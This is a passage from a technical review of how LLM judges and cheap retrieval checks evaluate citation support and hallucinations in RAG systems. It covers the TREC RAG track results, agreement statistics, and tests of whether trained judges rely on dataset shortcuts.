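LLM-AggreFact has only two labels, so it doesn't distinguish partial support, which is common in real citations. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on a three-level scale. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations of search technology, organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the RAG track, research groups submitted systems that answered questions from a collection of web passages and cited a source for each sentence.

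The study covered 45 systems and 36 topics. NIST's assessors and GPT-4o each read a sentence with the first passage it cited, then chose one of three grades:

- Full support: the passage supports all the information in the sentence.
- Partial support: the passage supports some of the information but not the rest.
- No support: the passage supports none of it.

The assessors worked from scratch on 22 topics. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's grade first and could change it. Their grades matched GPT-4o's exactly in 56% of cases when they worked from scratch and 72% when they saw its grade first.

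The second figure, 72%, is inflated by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a value one has already seen. An assessor who is unsure between full and partial support has little reason to overrule the grade on the screen. If assessors would have disagreed with GPT-4o in 44% of cases on their own, leaving its grade unchanged in just over a third of those cases would raise agreement to 72%.

GPT-4o chose full support where the assessor chose none in 5.9% of cases when assessors graded from scratch and 6.3% when they edited GPT-4o's grades, so the most glaring disagreements did not become rarer. This is consistent with assessors correcting obvious mistakes and letting doubtful cases pass. However, the two conditions used different topics, so some of the increase in agreement may come from easier material. Seeing GPT-4o's grade may also have helped assessors notice something they would have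 overlooked.

The counts show that GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors:

| Condition | Judge | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch (6,742 pairs) | Human | 2,752 (41%) | 1,652 (25%) | 2,338 (35%) |
| From scratch | GPT-4o | 3,110 (46%) | 2,421 (36%) | 1,211 (18%) |
| With editing (4,165 pairs) | Human | 1,812 (44%) | 1,076 (26%) | 1,277 (31%) |
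| With editing | GPT-4o | 2,045 (49%) | 1,330 (32%) | 790 (19%) |

When human assessors worked from scratch, GPT-4o chose "no support" about half as often as they did. In the most common disagreement, at 15.1% of all pairs, GPT-4o labeled the support as partial and the assessor chose "no support". If partial and no support count as one label, as in LLM-AggreFact, agreement rises from 56% to about 74%, based on the published figures.

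#### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

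Suppose two people label 100 claims, and each calls 90 supported and 10 unsupported. They agree on 86 claims. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. If each had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 86 matches would give a kappa of 0.72.

For the pairs graded from scratch in the TREC study, chance agreement, calculated from the counts, is about 34%. The observed agreement of 56% therefore gives a kappa of about 0.33, which is much weaker agreement than "more than half" might suggest.

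#### Who was right?

To find out whether GPT-4o or the human assessor was wrong when they disagreed, Thakur and colleagues randomly sampled 537 of the pairs in dispute. Another person and a second language model, Llama 3.1 405B, each graded these pairs from scratch.

| Original condition | New judge | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with the first human |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Independent human | 0.29 | −0.03 |
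| From scratch | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| With editing | Independent human | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| With editing | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | −0.06 |

For the pairs originally graded from scratch, the independent person matched GPT-4o in 51% of cases and the first assessor in 31%. In the other 18%, all three gave different grades. The kappas are low partly because the sample included only pairs that GPT-4o and the assessor had graded differently, so a third judge could match at most one of them.

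The result is a reason not to treat a single person's grade as the truth, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o was reliable. The independent judge disagreed with nearly half of GPT-4o's grades in this sample, and was also only one person. That judge chose full support for 50% of the sample, while both language models chose partial support for about half of it and the first assessors chose no support for 47%. These differences seem to reflect different standards as much as mistakes. The two language models agreed closely, but this is weak evidence that either was right, because similar models can make the same errors.

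The human assessors and GPT-4o also made clear mistakes. One assessor chose "no support" for a sentence stating that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, even though the cited passage gave those ages. Assessors sometimes missed facts in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o occasionally overlooked the end of a sentence, or rated a passage as partial support when it shared only the sentence's theme.

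Disagreements over single sentences partly cancel out when the goal is to rank systems. Thakur and colleagues gave full support 1 point and partial support half a point, then averaged the points for each system. The human and GPT-4o rankings had a Kendall's tau above 0.79, so roughly nine in ten pairs of systems were in the same order in both. The scores themselves were less similar, averaging about 0.53 with the human grades and 0.64 with GPT-4o's over all the pairs graded from scratch.

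### The 2025 track

The next edition used longer questions and a different model, GPT-OSS 120B. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports support scores from both the model and NIST's assessors on 17 topics. The model was again more lenient, giving most systems higher scores than the assessors did. The system that both ranked first averaged 0.84 support per citation from the assessors and 0.95 from the model.

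The organizers consider GPT-OSS 120B a reliable substitute for people when ranking systems, but it could still put two systems in the wrong order. People scored one system based on GPT-4.5 at 0.51 and another based on GPT-5 at 0.41, while GPT-OSS 120B scored them at 0.57 and 0.68.

The 2025 track also asked models to grade the relevance of passages from 0 to 4, according to how many parts of a question each passage answered. The best model matched the human grade for only 34% of passages, with a kappa of 0.21. Another entry matched 32%, but its kappa was 0.01, so it did barely better than chance. These grades measure something different from the levels in ME-FEVER, but the results still suggest that people need to check a language model's relevance grades.

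### HALU-J's human check

Wang and colleagues checked part of their evaluation against human judgment by scoring 100 critiques themselves. Their scores had a correlation of 0.70 with GPT-4-Turbo's. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4-Turbo could tell good critiques from bad ones by the researchers' standards. Independent annotators would have provided a stronger test, since the researchers had also decided what a good critique should look like.

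A correlation of 0.70 allows for a lot of disagreement about individual critiques. It would also be the same if GPT-4-Turbo had scored every critique 10 points too high. It is therefore little help in interpreting small gaps, such as the one between HALU-J's average of 83.90 and GPT-4o's 85.85.

The check validates only the critique scores, not HALU-J's accuracy or its evidence-matching rate. To validate those two figures, people would need to read the finished evidence sets without seeing the labels, then give their own verdicts and sort the passages. Their agreement with one another would also show how high a judge could reasonably score.

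## Can a simple retrieval check do the same job?

A search system already scores how well each passage matches a query, so a developer could reuse such scores to check claims instead of running a judge. These checks are fast and need little or no extra training. They are good at finding passages on the right subject, but most can't tell whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. The exception is an entailment check, which uses a small model trained for natural language inference and so works much like a judge.

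### Four cheap checks

Word overlap is the share of a claim's words that also appear in the evidence:

overlap(*c*, *e*) = |*T*(*c*) ∩ *T*(*e*)| / |*T*(*c*)|.

*T*(*c*) is the set of distinct words in the claim and *T*(*e*) is the set in the evidence, both without common words such as "the" and "is". *RAGScope* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the share of overlapping words from 1 to get a risk score. The score rises when the claim contains names or numbers that the evidence lacks. But it also rises when the claim uses synonyms, and it ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

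Embedding similarity can recognize related meanings even when the words differ. An embedding model, like a dense retriever, gives texts on similar subjects similar vectors, or lists of numbers. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores a whole answer by finding the most similar passage sentence for each answer sentence, then averaging the results. It also finds the lowest-scoring sentence, because an average can hide a single invented one.

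Sudjianto and colleagues recommended such measures to banks, partly because a formula is easier to explain than a language model's verdict. But a transparent formula can still measure the wrong thing. Marín (2026) points out in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* that training an embedding model pulls together texts with the same vocabulary and topic, whether or not they are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" should therefore fit the question "What is the capital of Australia?" about equally well.

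A reranker takes the claim and the passage together as input and returns one relevance score, *f*(*c*, *e*). It can use the relationships between words in the two texts, which a model that embeds each text separately cannot do. But it is trained to rank useful passages first, and a passage that refutes a claim is as useful to a searcher as one that supports it.

An entailment check estimates the probability that a passage establishes a sentence. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, scores an answer with sentences *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on by

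support(*r*) = minⱼ max_*d* *P*(*d* entails *rⱼ*),

where *d* runs over the retrieved documents. Each sentence gets the score of its best document, and the answer gets the score of its worst sentence. If three sentences have best scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, the answer scores 0.20.

This is the only one of the four checks designed to measure support, and it can in principle recognize a negation or a swapped name. But it considers one document at a time, so it would reject the claim about the Marlow Library's architect, which needs two passages to support it.

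### Word overlap in the Aegean Sea example

Word overlap doesn't measure whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. Without common words, the ME-FEVER claim "The Aegean Sea is far from the Black Sea" has four distinct words: "Aegean", "sea", "far" and "black". The decisive passage, which mentions the straits that connect the two seas, refutes the claim but contains all of these words except "far", so the overlap is 75%.

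The one missing word makes the claim false, but the overlap score counts it like any other word. If the claim said "close to" instead of "far from", the passage would support it. The overlap would still be 75% because "close" is missing too, so no threshold could accept the true version and reject the false one.

Overlap does much better at ranking the eight pieces of evidence for this claim. The decisive passage comes first with 75%, the four background paragraphs and the misleading passage have 50%, and the two unrelated biographies have 0%. The misleading passage ranks below the decisive one only because it has the plural "Seas". A program that treated "sea" and "seas" as the same word would give both passages the same score.

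A simple word count can do part of the sorting that HALU-J learned, but it can't produce the verdict. Wang and colleagues compared HALU-J only with other language models, so their results don't show how well a small entailment model would do on ME-FEVER.

### A test of embedding-based detection

In December 2025, Sinha tested low-compute checks on four collections of answers. In the first, based on the Natural Questions dataset, the hallucinations were correct answers to other questions on similar topics. The other three were HaluEval, which contains wrong answers from ChatGPT, WikiBio, which contains biographies by GPT-3, and RAGTruth, which contains answers and summaries by several models.

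Sinha ranked a set of known hallucinations by their risk scores and set the threshold low enough to catch about 95% of them. With 600 hallucinations, the threshold is the 31st-lowest score. This method, called conformal prediction, keeps the catch rate close to its target on new examples of the same kind, but it doesn't limit false alarms.

| Dataset | Hallucinations caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
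| Natural Questions, swapped answers | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | 96.5% | 50.0% |

At this setting, random scores would flag about 95% of all answers, whether hallucinated or faithful. The check therefore did no better than chance on HaluEval and only slightly better on RAGTruth, but it separated the swapped answers perfectly.

The scores in the table give equal weight to embedding similarity, entailment and the similarity of individual words, although Sinha presents these results as a failure of embeddings. On HaluEval, each of the three also failed when used alone, with false alarm rates of 98% to 100%.

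Sinha then tried stronger methods on HaluEval, including a judge based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Method | Hallucinations caught | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% | 46.0% |
| BGE reranker | 94.9% | 99% | 46.5% |
| Two inference models combined | 93.2% | 57% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 67.0% | 7% | 80.0% |

### Problems with the comparison

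The judge had a false alarm rate of 7%, compared with 100% for embeddings, but it also missed a third of the hallucinations. Any check raises fewer false alarms if it is allowed to miss more. Sinha estimated that if embeddings also caught only 67% of the hallucinations, their false alarm rate would still be about 78%, which is about 71 points higher than the judge's.

The combined inference models did not get the same adjustment. They caught 93% of the hallucinations, with a 57% false alarm rate. That rate would fall if they were adjusted to miss a third of the hallucinations, as the judge did, but the study does not report by how much. It gives good evidence that the judge is better than embeddings on this dataset, but much weaker evidence that it is better than the inference models.

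Sinha attributes the judge's success to reasoning, but the judge was prompted to answer with a single word, "faithful" or "hallucination", so it wrote no reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the judge was a larger model that could compare the details of the two texts.

HaluEval is also a doubtful test of naturally occurring errors, although the study calls its hallucinations real. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and the relevant text, then told it to write a plausible wrong answer. ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers in different ways, then chose the more plausible one. One example in the prompt changes "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70".

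HaluEval contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses, and people who checked them found hallucinations in 977. But Sinha used wrong answers paired with correct ones, which matches the part of HaluEval written on request. The errors in the Natural Questions and HaluEval tests are therefore both artificial, though the swapped answers in Natural Questions differ from the passage much more than a changed highway number in HaluEval does.

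The errors in RAGTruth and WikiBio arose naturally, but the study has few faithful answers from either. The RAGTruth figure is based on 65 faithful answers and has a 95% interval of 77.2% to 94.5%. WikiBio has 238 biographies, 92% of them hallucinated, so the 50% rate is based on at most about 19 faithful ones. Neither test included the judge.

These small samples also make it hard to accept Sinha's suggestion that better language models make errors that are harder for embeddings to detect. Within RAGTruth, the false alarm rate was similar across model families, at 89% for OpenAI's models, 88% for Mistral and 86% for Llama 2.

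### Later studies

Liu and colleagues found that simple checks are more informative than Sinha's results suggest. They measured AUROC, the probability that a check gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Unlike Sinha's false alarm rates, AUROC does not depend on a single threshold.

The table shows their results for plain word overlap on the six parts of HaluBench, a collection of 14,900 answers:

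| Source of the answers | AUROC of word overlap |
|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.894 |
| CovidQA | 0.731 |
| RAGTruth | 0.702 |
| PubMedQA | 0.540 |
| DROP | 0.509 |
| FinanceBench | 0.487 |

Overlap did best on HaluEval, where every similar check had failed in Sinha's study. Embeddings can work there too. Marín divided the angle between answer and question by the angle between answer and passage, so a value above 1 means the answer is closer to the passage than to the question. Correct HaluEval answers averaged 1.18 and hallucinated ones 0.91, and the mean AUROC over five embedding models was 0.805.

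The conflict probably arises because HaluEval's correct and wrong answers differ in style. According to *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), choosing the shorter answer in each pair is right 95.9% of the time. A classifier that saw only the words of the answers, without the passage, reached 0.966. Word overlap may benefit because the wrong answers are usually longer and so have more chances to include a word the passage lacks. Cosine similarity could suffer because a correct answer of one or two words may resemble a whole passage less than a wrong sentence does. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

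In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found a similar contrast between datasets. A comparison of the wording of hallucinated and correct answers scored 0.98 on HaluEval but about 0.50 on RAGTruth. HaluEval is therefore poor evidence for or against simple checks.

RAGTruth is more informative because its errors were made without anyone asking for them. Liu and colleagues also tested ROUGE-L, which measures overlap by counting words that appear in the same order as in the passage. It scored 0.739 on answers to questions, 0.694 on summaries and 0.713 on texts written from structured data. It would rank about seven in ten pairs correctly, which is useful but far from reliable.

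On the three tasks together, ROUGE-L scored 0.792, compared with 0.560 for a small entailment model and 0.655 for HHEM, Vectara's hallucination detector. The pooled score somewhat overstates how well word overlap detects hallucinations. Hallucinations were much more common in the texts generated from structured data (64%) than in the answers to questions (18%), so a check can raise its pooled score by telling the tasks apart.

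The entailment model was also at a disadvantage because it saw only the three passage sentences with the most words in common with the answer. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, used a larger entailment model, gave it all of the passage in five chunks and scored each sentence of an answer separately. The table compares its AUROC with those of two judges on the same sentences:

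| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| MiniCheck judge | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Prompted judge, 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The judges ranked sentences better on all three datasets, although MiniCheck's advantage on RAGBench was small. This is fairer evidence for Sinha's general conclusion, because AUROC compares the methods at every threshold and the errors are ones that models made without being told to. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also found that a prompted judge often rivaled methods trained on labeled examples at detecting naturally occurring errors. But all the detectors it tested did considerably worse on these errors than on artificial ones.

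Similarity checks can even do worse than guessing. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), cosine similarity and word overlap scored 0.41 to 0.42 on 5,000 test examples, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Cost

In tests by Liu and colleagues, word overlap took 0.67 milliseconds per answer on an ordinary processor. ROUGE-L took 3.64 milliseconds, the small entailment model took 146 and HHEM took 223. Sinha paid about $0.02 for 200 verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, or $0.10 per 1,000.

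These differences matter mainly at scale. The figures from *MiniCheck* imply that checking 1,000 short biographies can take 205,000 comparisons of a claim with a document. At the speeds above, word overlap would need a little over two minutes and the small entailment model more than eight hours, while GPT-4o-mini would cost about $20. These are rough estimates because the tests measured whole answers instead of single claims.

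A small trained judge removes much of a simple retrieval check's compute advantage. Bouke estimates that MiniCheck needed 717 billion arithmetic operations per RAGTruth sentence, while the prompted judge needed 20,376 billion, or 28 times as many. The prompted judge's AUROC was only 0.022 higher.

Bouke also tested a check that needs neither labels nor a trained judge. It measures how much the passage raises the probability that a language model gives to a sentence:

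gap = mean log *p*(word | passage) − mean log *p*(word | no passage).

A sentence that the passage supports should become much more likely when the model can read the passage. A check based on this idea, using a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.717 on RAGTruth and needed 429 billion operations. It saved less than half of MiniCheck's computation and was much less accurate. It worked worst on short answers that a model could produce from memory, because reading the passage makes them only slightly more likely.

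Combining this check with others helped only the weaker ones. When Bouke added the gap and related measures from a 14-billion-parameter model, the entailment model's AUROC on RAGTruth rose from 0.721 to 0.793. The same addition hardly changed MiniCheck's AUROC when MiniCheck was given the full passage, and it did not improve the prompted judge's.

### Where cheap checks remain useful

A relevance score is best used for its original purpose, finding passages for a judge to read. Checks that need little compute can also catch an answer that belongs to a different question, as Sinha's swapped answers show. Such errors can come from a software fault that attaches the wrong document to an answer, and running a judge on every answer just to find them would be wasteful.

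A simple check can also decide which answers go to a judge. Liu and colleagues tested this on 900 RAGTruth answers to questions, about 160 of which were unfaithful. A developer who accepted the half with the lowest ROUGE-L risk would send only the other half to a judge, but would accept about 30 of the 160 unfaithful answers. With 900 summaries, the developer would accept about 56 of the 204 unfaithful ones.

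They also trained a simple classifier to combine overlap with other surface features, such as answer length and the share of numbers found in the passage. It worked well on HaluBench, with an AUROC of 0.879, when its training data included examples from every source. When they trained it on five sources and tested it on the sixth, its average AUROC fell to 0.466, compared with 0.644 for plain overlap. On RAGTruth, it scored 0.218, which means it ranked most pairs the wrong way round.

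Training the classifier instead on 50 labeled examples from the new source raised the average to 0.665. A developer without labels is therefore better off with the plain formula, and one with a few dozen can expect only a small improvement from training the classifier.

Even a well-calibrated filter tends to miss some kinds of error. For example, an answer that copies most of its words from the passage but reverses the meaning gets a low risk score, so the filter would accept it without sending it to a judge.

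## Do judges trained on constructed evidence learn to check, or learn how the data was made?

A judge can score well on constructed evidence without checking anything if the construction left patterns that give away the label. An ordinary test set can't reveal this, because it comes from the same process as the training data and contains the same patterns. HALU-J's accuracy of 0.91 on ME-FEVER could therefore come partly or wholly from such patterns.

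Researchers can look for shortcuts by hiding the evidence from a judge, changing how the data is constructed, or testing the judge on errors that nobody planted. Wang and colleagues reported no shortcut tests for ME-FEVER, so most of what follows comes from other datasets.

### Five kinds of evidence

Qiu and colleagues built SURE-RAG, a system that decides whether retrieved passages support a model's answer, along with a benchmark for testing it. The benchmark has 4,026 examples from 900 questions in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need facts from more than one passage. Each example pairs an answer with an average of five passages, in one of five conditions:

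- Full: the passages contain every necessary fact, plus some distractors. The label is "supported".
- Partial: at least one necessary fact is missing. The label is "insufficient".
- Hard-insufficient: the passages are on topic or share many words with the question, but lack the required relation or step. The label is "insufficient".
- Irrelevant: the passages are all distractors. The label is "insufficient".
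- Refuting: the necessary facts are present, but the answer is wrong. The label is "refuted".

For the refuting condition, the researchers kept the original evidence and altered the answer by swapping a name, changing a number, shifting a date or flipping yes and no. They banned answers of the form "not X", which a model could spot without reading anything else. GPT-4o accepted 260 of 300 sampled refutations as valid, so perhaps 13% of these labels are wrong.

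ME-FEVER has no equivalent of the partial condition.

### From passage scores to a verdict

SURE-RAG gives DeBERTa the question, the answer and one passage at a time, and DeBERTa estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the answer, refutes it or is neutral. The training labels count a necessary fact as supportive even if that fact can't settle the answer alone.

The simplest ways to combine these scores are to take the maximum or the mean. Suppose two necessary passages each have a support score of 0.9 and three distractors each have 0.05. The maximum is 0.9 and the mean is 0.39. If another distractor replaces one of the necessary passages, the mean falls to 0.22, but the maximum is still 0.9 even though the evidence is no longer sufficient. The mean fails when one passage out of five decisively refutes the answer. If that passage has a refutation score of 0.95 and the four neutral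 passages each have 0.02, the mean is only 0.21.

SURE-RAG instead summarizes the scores in features that include the strongest support and refutation, the average neutral score, the disagreement between passages and the uncertainty of the search. A logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, turns these into a verdict. SURE-RAG never processes two passages together, so it can detect a missing fact only indirectly, for instance because fewer passages look supportive.

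| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Maximum over passages | 0.595 |
| Word overlap only | 0.610 |
| Mean over passages | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.728 |
| SURE-RAG without retrieval scores | 0.837 |
| DeBERTa reading all passages together | 0.889 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.895 |

SURE-RAG clearly beat GPT-4o, but it had trained on examples built the same way as the test examples, while GPT-4o had only instructions and gave its label without writing any reasoning.

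The retrieval scores are also suspect because they came from the construction of the benchmark and could carry information that a real search system would not have. Without them, SURE-RAG lost 5.8 points and fell below the version of DeBERTa that reads all the passages at once. Replacing them with scores from BM25, a standard word-matching search method, gave almost the same result, 0.835. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the retrieval scores do not drive the result, because SURE-RAG still beat the mean by a wide margin. Their reasoning is fair but incomplete. Removing the features for disagreement, conflict or claim coverage did not lower the score, so of these four kinds of feature, only the retrieval scores made a measurable difference.

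SURE-RAG can also filter answers by subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the probability of support and accepting only those that score above a threshold. When it accepted the highest-scoring 30% of answers, 16.4% of them lacked support, compared with 25.9% for the mean. The advantage mostly disappeared once the systems accepted half of the answers or more. This is partly because the published error rates imply that only about a third of the answers were supported, so even a perfect system would have to accept many unsupported ones.

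### The artifact ratio and evidence swaps

To look for shortcuts, Qiu and colleagues trained baselines that see too little to do the task properly. One sees only the evidence, one only its length and one only the word overlap, while another sees no evidence at all. The artifact ratio compares the best of these with the real system:

artifact ratio = macro-F1 of the best shortcut baseline / macro-F1 of SURE-RAG.

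A ratio near or above 1 means that a model can do the task without checking the evidence. This happened in a pilot version of the benchmark made from SciFact:

| Information available to the baseline | Score relative to SURE-RAG in the SciFact pilot |
|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.92 |
| Length only | 1.21 |
| Evidence only | 1.29 |
| Word overlap only | 1.41 |

The researchers made the insufficient examples by removing or replacing the decisive sentences, which probably changed length and overlap as well as the label. They kept the pilot only as a warning.

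On the HotpotQA benchmark, the highest ratio was 0.68, again from word overlap. Overlap probably helps because an altered name or number often doesn't appear in the passages. Qiu and colleagues call this a moderate risk and describe the benchmark as controlled but not free of shortcuts. A system can reach the same verdicts for better reasons, so a ratio of 0.68 doesn't mean that 68% of SURE-RAG's score comes from overlap. A low ratio also can't rule out shortcuts that the baselines didn't test.

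The researchers then tested whether SURE-RAG's output depended on the evidence by swapping the evidence while keeping the question and answer the same. SURE-RAG always gave a higher probability of support to full evidence than to partial, hard-insufficient or irrelevant evidence. The average drop was 0.42 for partial evidence and 0.77 to 0.80 for the other two. A system that ignored the passages would fail this test, but one that measured word overlap might pass it because degraded evidence tends to share fewer words with the question and answer.

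### The reversal on HaluBench

Qiu and colleagues also tested both systems on HaluBench, the collection of answers that Liu and colleagues used for word overlap. The task was to find unsafe answers, those that the evidence does not support. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.739. SURE-RAG scored 0.334, below the best simple pooling method at 0.486. GPT-4o was right and SURE-RAG wrong in 291 cases, and the reverse was true in 113.

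They attribute the reversal to unfamiliar subjects, longer natural answers, labels that do not match SURE-RAG's, and the lack of controlled evidence conditions. They consider checking whether evidence is sufficient and detecting natural hallucinations to be distinct problems that suit different kinds of model.

The result fits another explanation equally well, which is that SURE-RAG had learned patterns in its own benchmark. Retraining it on part of HaluBench would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers did not try this. HaluBench is also partly constructed, because it includes answers from HaluEval. An F1 score depends on a decision threshold, so a badly placed threshold could explain some of the drop.

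HALU-J shows the same pattern less dramatically, since it beat GPT-4o only on tests built from FEVER.

### Changing only the insufficient evidence

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* reports a cleaner test by the same three researchers, who varied only the evidence for claims labeled "not enough information". A verifier trained with a fixed marker in place of evidence scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on test examples with the same marker, but 0.000 on examples with related but insufficient passages. Both scores were the same in all 15 runs, five with each of three small models. Smaller tests on FEVER and HoVer, a dataset of claims that need several facts to verify, gave the same result.

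The verifier was confident in its errors, giving the correct label an average probability of 0.013 on the 54 cases that people had checked. A verifier trained with random, unrelated passages did only slightly better. It recognized 21.6% of the checked cases and accepted 57.4% as supported, apparently because it had learned to treat a change of topic as the sign of missing evidence.

Fine-tuning can remove a skill that a model already has. Qwen2.5-7B recognized 96.3% of the checked cases before fine-tuning, but only 1.1% after training with the marker. The first figure somewhat overstates its skill, because the untrained model chose "not enough information" for 45.3% of all test claims when only 34.5% deserved it. Training on related passages instead reduced recognition only slightly and raised the F1 score for refuted claims from 0.53 to 0.78.

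ME-FEVER includes unrelated passages with claims of every label, so a judge can't learn to label a claim neutral just because such passages are present. It could still learn to do so when the original passage is missing.

### Hiding the evidence

ME-FEVER inherits a weakness from FEVER, whose claims contain cues to their own labels. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) showed that classifiers that saw only the claim could compete with leading systems that also read the evidence. Models trained on FEVER did significantly worse on the paper's test set, which was built without these cues.

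*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, another small model, reached 61.5% accuracy on FEVER from the claim alone and 88.9% with evidence. Without the claims labeled "not enough information", the figures were 79.1% and 92.2%. Evidence helped in both cases, but a judge could get most true and false claims right without it. Nobody has published the same test for HALU-J. The test would require training a copy of HALU-J on claims and verdicts alone.

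In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) fine-tuned DeBERTa as a hallucination detector on 21,000 HaluEval examples, each with a source text, a prompt and a response. They then removed the source texts from the test examples and measured the F1 score again.

| Task | With the source | Without the source |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
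| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Summarization | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| All tasks | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Chundru and Biswas conclude that the detector performs genuine entailment reasoning. The summarization result supports them, because flagging every summary would score 0.67, so the detector could do little without the source. The question-answering result is evidence against them, because the detector scores 0.96 without the passage and so hardly needs to check anything. This fits the earlier finding that HaluEval's wrong answers are usually longer. The test may also understate the problem, because a detector trained without sources could learn to use the remaining cues better.

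The skill did not transfer to SciFact. On 106 claims, the detector had an accuracy of 0.349 and an F1 score of 0.517, the same scores it would get by flagging every claim. SciFact differs from HaluEval in vocabulary and reasoning as well as in construction, so shortcuts may not be the only cause.

### Style cues in ME-FEVER

In ME-FEVER, writing style could reveal which passage matters. The published Aegean Sea example shows that passages from FEVER keep that dataset's space before each comma and full stop, while the passages from GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo read as ordinary prose.

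Of the eight passages, only the decisive one and the two biographies of film and television figures have the odd spacing. A judge could ignore every passage with normal spacing, then discard the two biographies because they don't mention the sea. Only the decisive passage would remain, leaving an ordinary FEVER claim with one piece of evidence, and the misleading passage would no longer matter.

This is an inference from a single example, and Wang and colleagues did not test it. HALU-J was about as accurate on ME-FEVER as on single-evidence FEVER, which could mean either that it found the original passage by its style or that it had learned to ignore distractions. Spacing, length and subject together would sort all eight passages in the example correctly, so HALU-J's evidence-matching rate of 68% suggests that it did not make full use of them. Correcting the spacing in the test set and running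 HALU-J again would be an easy first check, and rewriting every passage in one style would be a stronger one.

The misleading passages may contain another cue, because they all suggest the opposite of the right verdict. A judge could learn to choose the opposite of whatever verdict a passage suggests. This habit would cause errors outside ME-FEVER, since passages in real search results that hint at a verdict often hint at the right one.

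*Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly a detector can depend on style. The researchers trained detectors on original news articles by people and versions altered by language models. The detectors saw only the article and had no source to check it against. The researchers then had Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rewrite 290 truthful Russian articles without changing any facts. The table shows the share of articles that each detector flagged as hallucinated.

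| Article | ReMBERT | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful, by a person | 35.2% | 22.1% |
| Truthful, rewritten by a model | 100% | 58.6% |
| False, by a person | 100% | 96.2% |
| False, by a model | 98.6% | 89.3% |

ReMBERT flagged every truthful rewrite, so it couldn't distinguish true from false among machine-written articles. mDeBERTa still could to some extent. Both flagged nearly all the human-written false articles, so machine style was not their only cue. But those articles came from a fact-checking archive and differed from the truthful ones in source and tone, which may have helped the models flag them. The parallel with ME-FEVER is loose, because machine style there marks the added passages rather than the label.

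### Errors that nobody planted

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* introduced TRIVIA+, a benchmark of 3,224 answers that three language models wrote from supplied texts without being asked to make mistakes. Up to six people labeled each sentence, and 35% of the answers contained a hallucination.

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, the base model for HALU-J, on each dataset's training examples. They compared it with a prompted judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

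| Dataset | Errors | Fine-tuned: F1 | Prompted: F1 | Fine-tuned: AUROC | Prompted: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Written on request | 0.996 | 0.825 | 0.999 | 0.815 |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 0.671 | 0.617 | 0.871 | 0.825 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.663 | 0.694 | 0.777 | 0.766 |

The F1 scores exaggerate the contrast between datasets, because half of the HaluEval answers are hallucinated, a larger share than in the other two. AUROC does not depend on that share and shows the same pattern. The fine-tuned judge was almost perfect on errors written on request and much worse on natural ones. The prompted judge, which had no chance to learn how ChatGPT writes wrong answers, did about equally well on HaluEval and RAGTruth.

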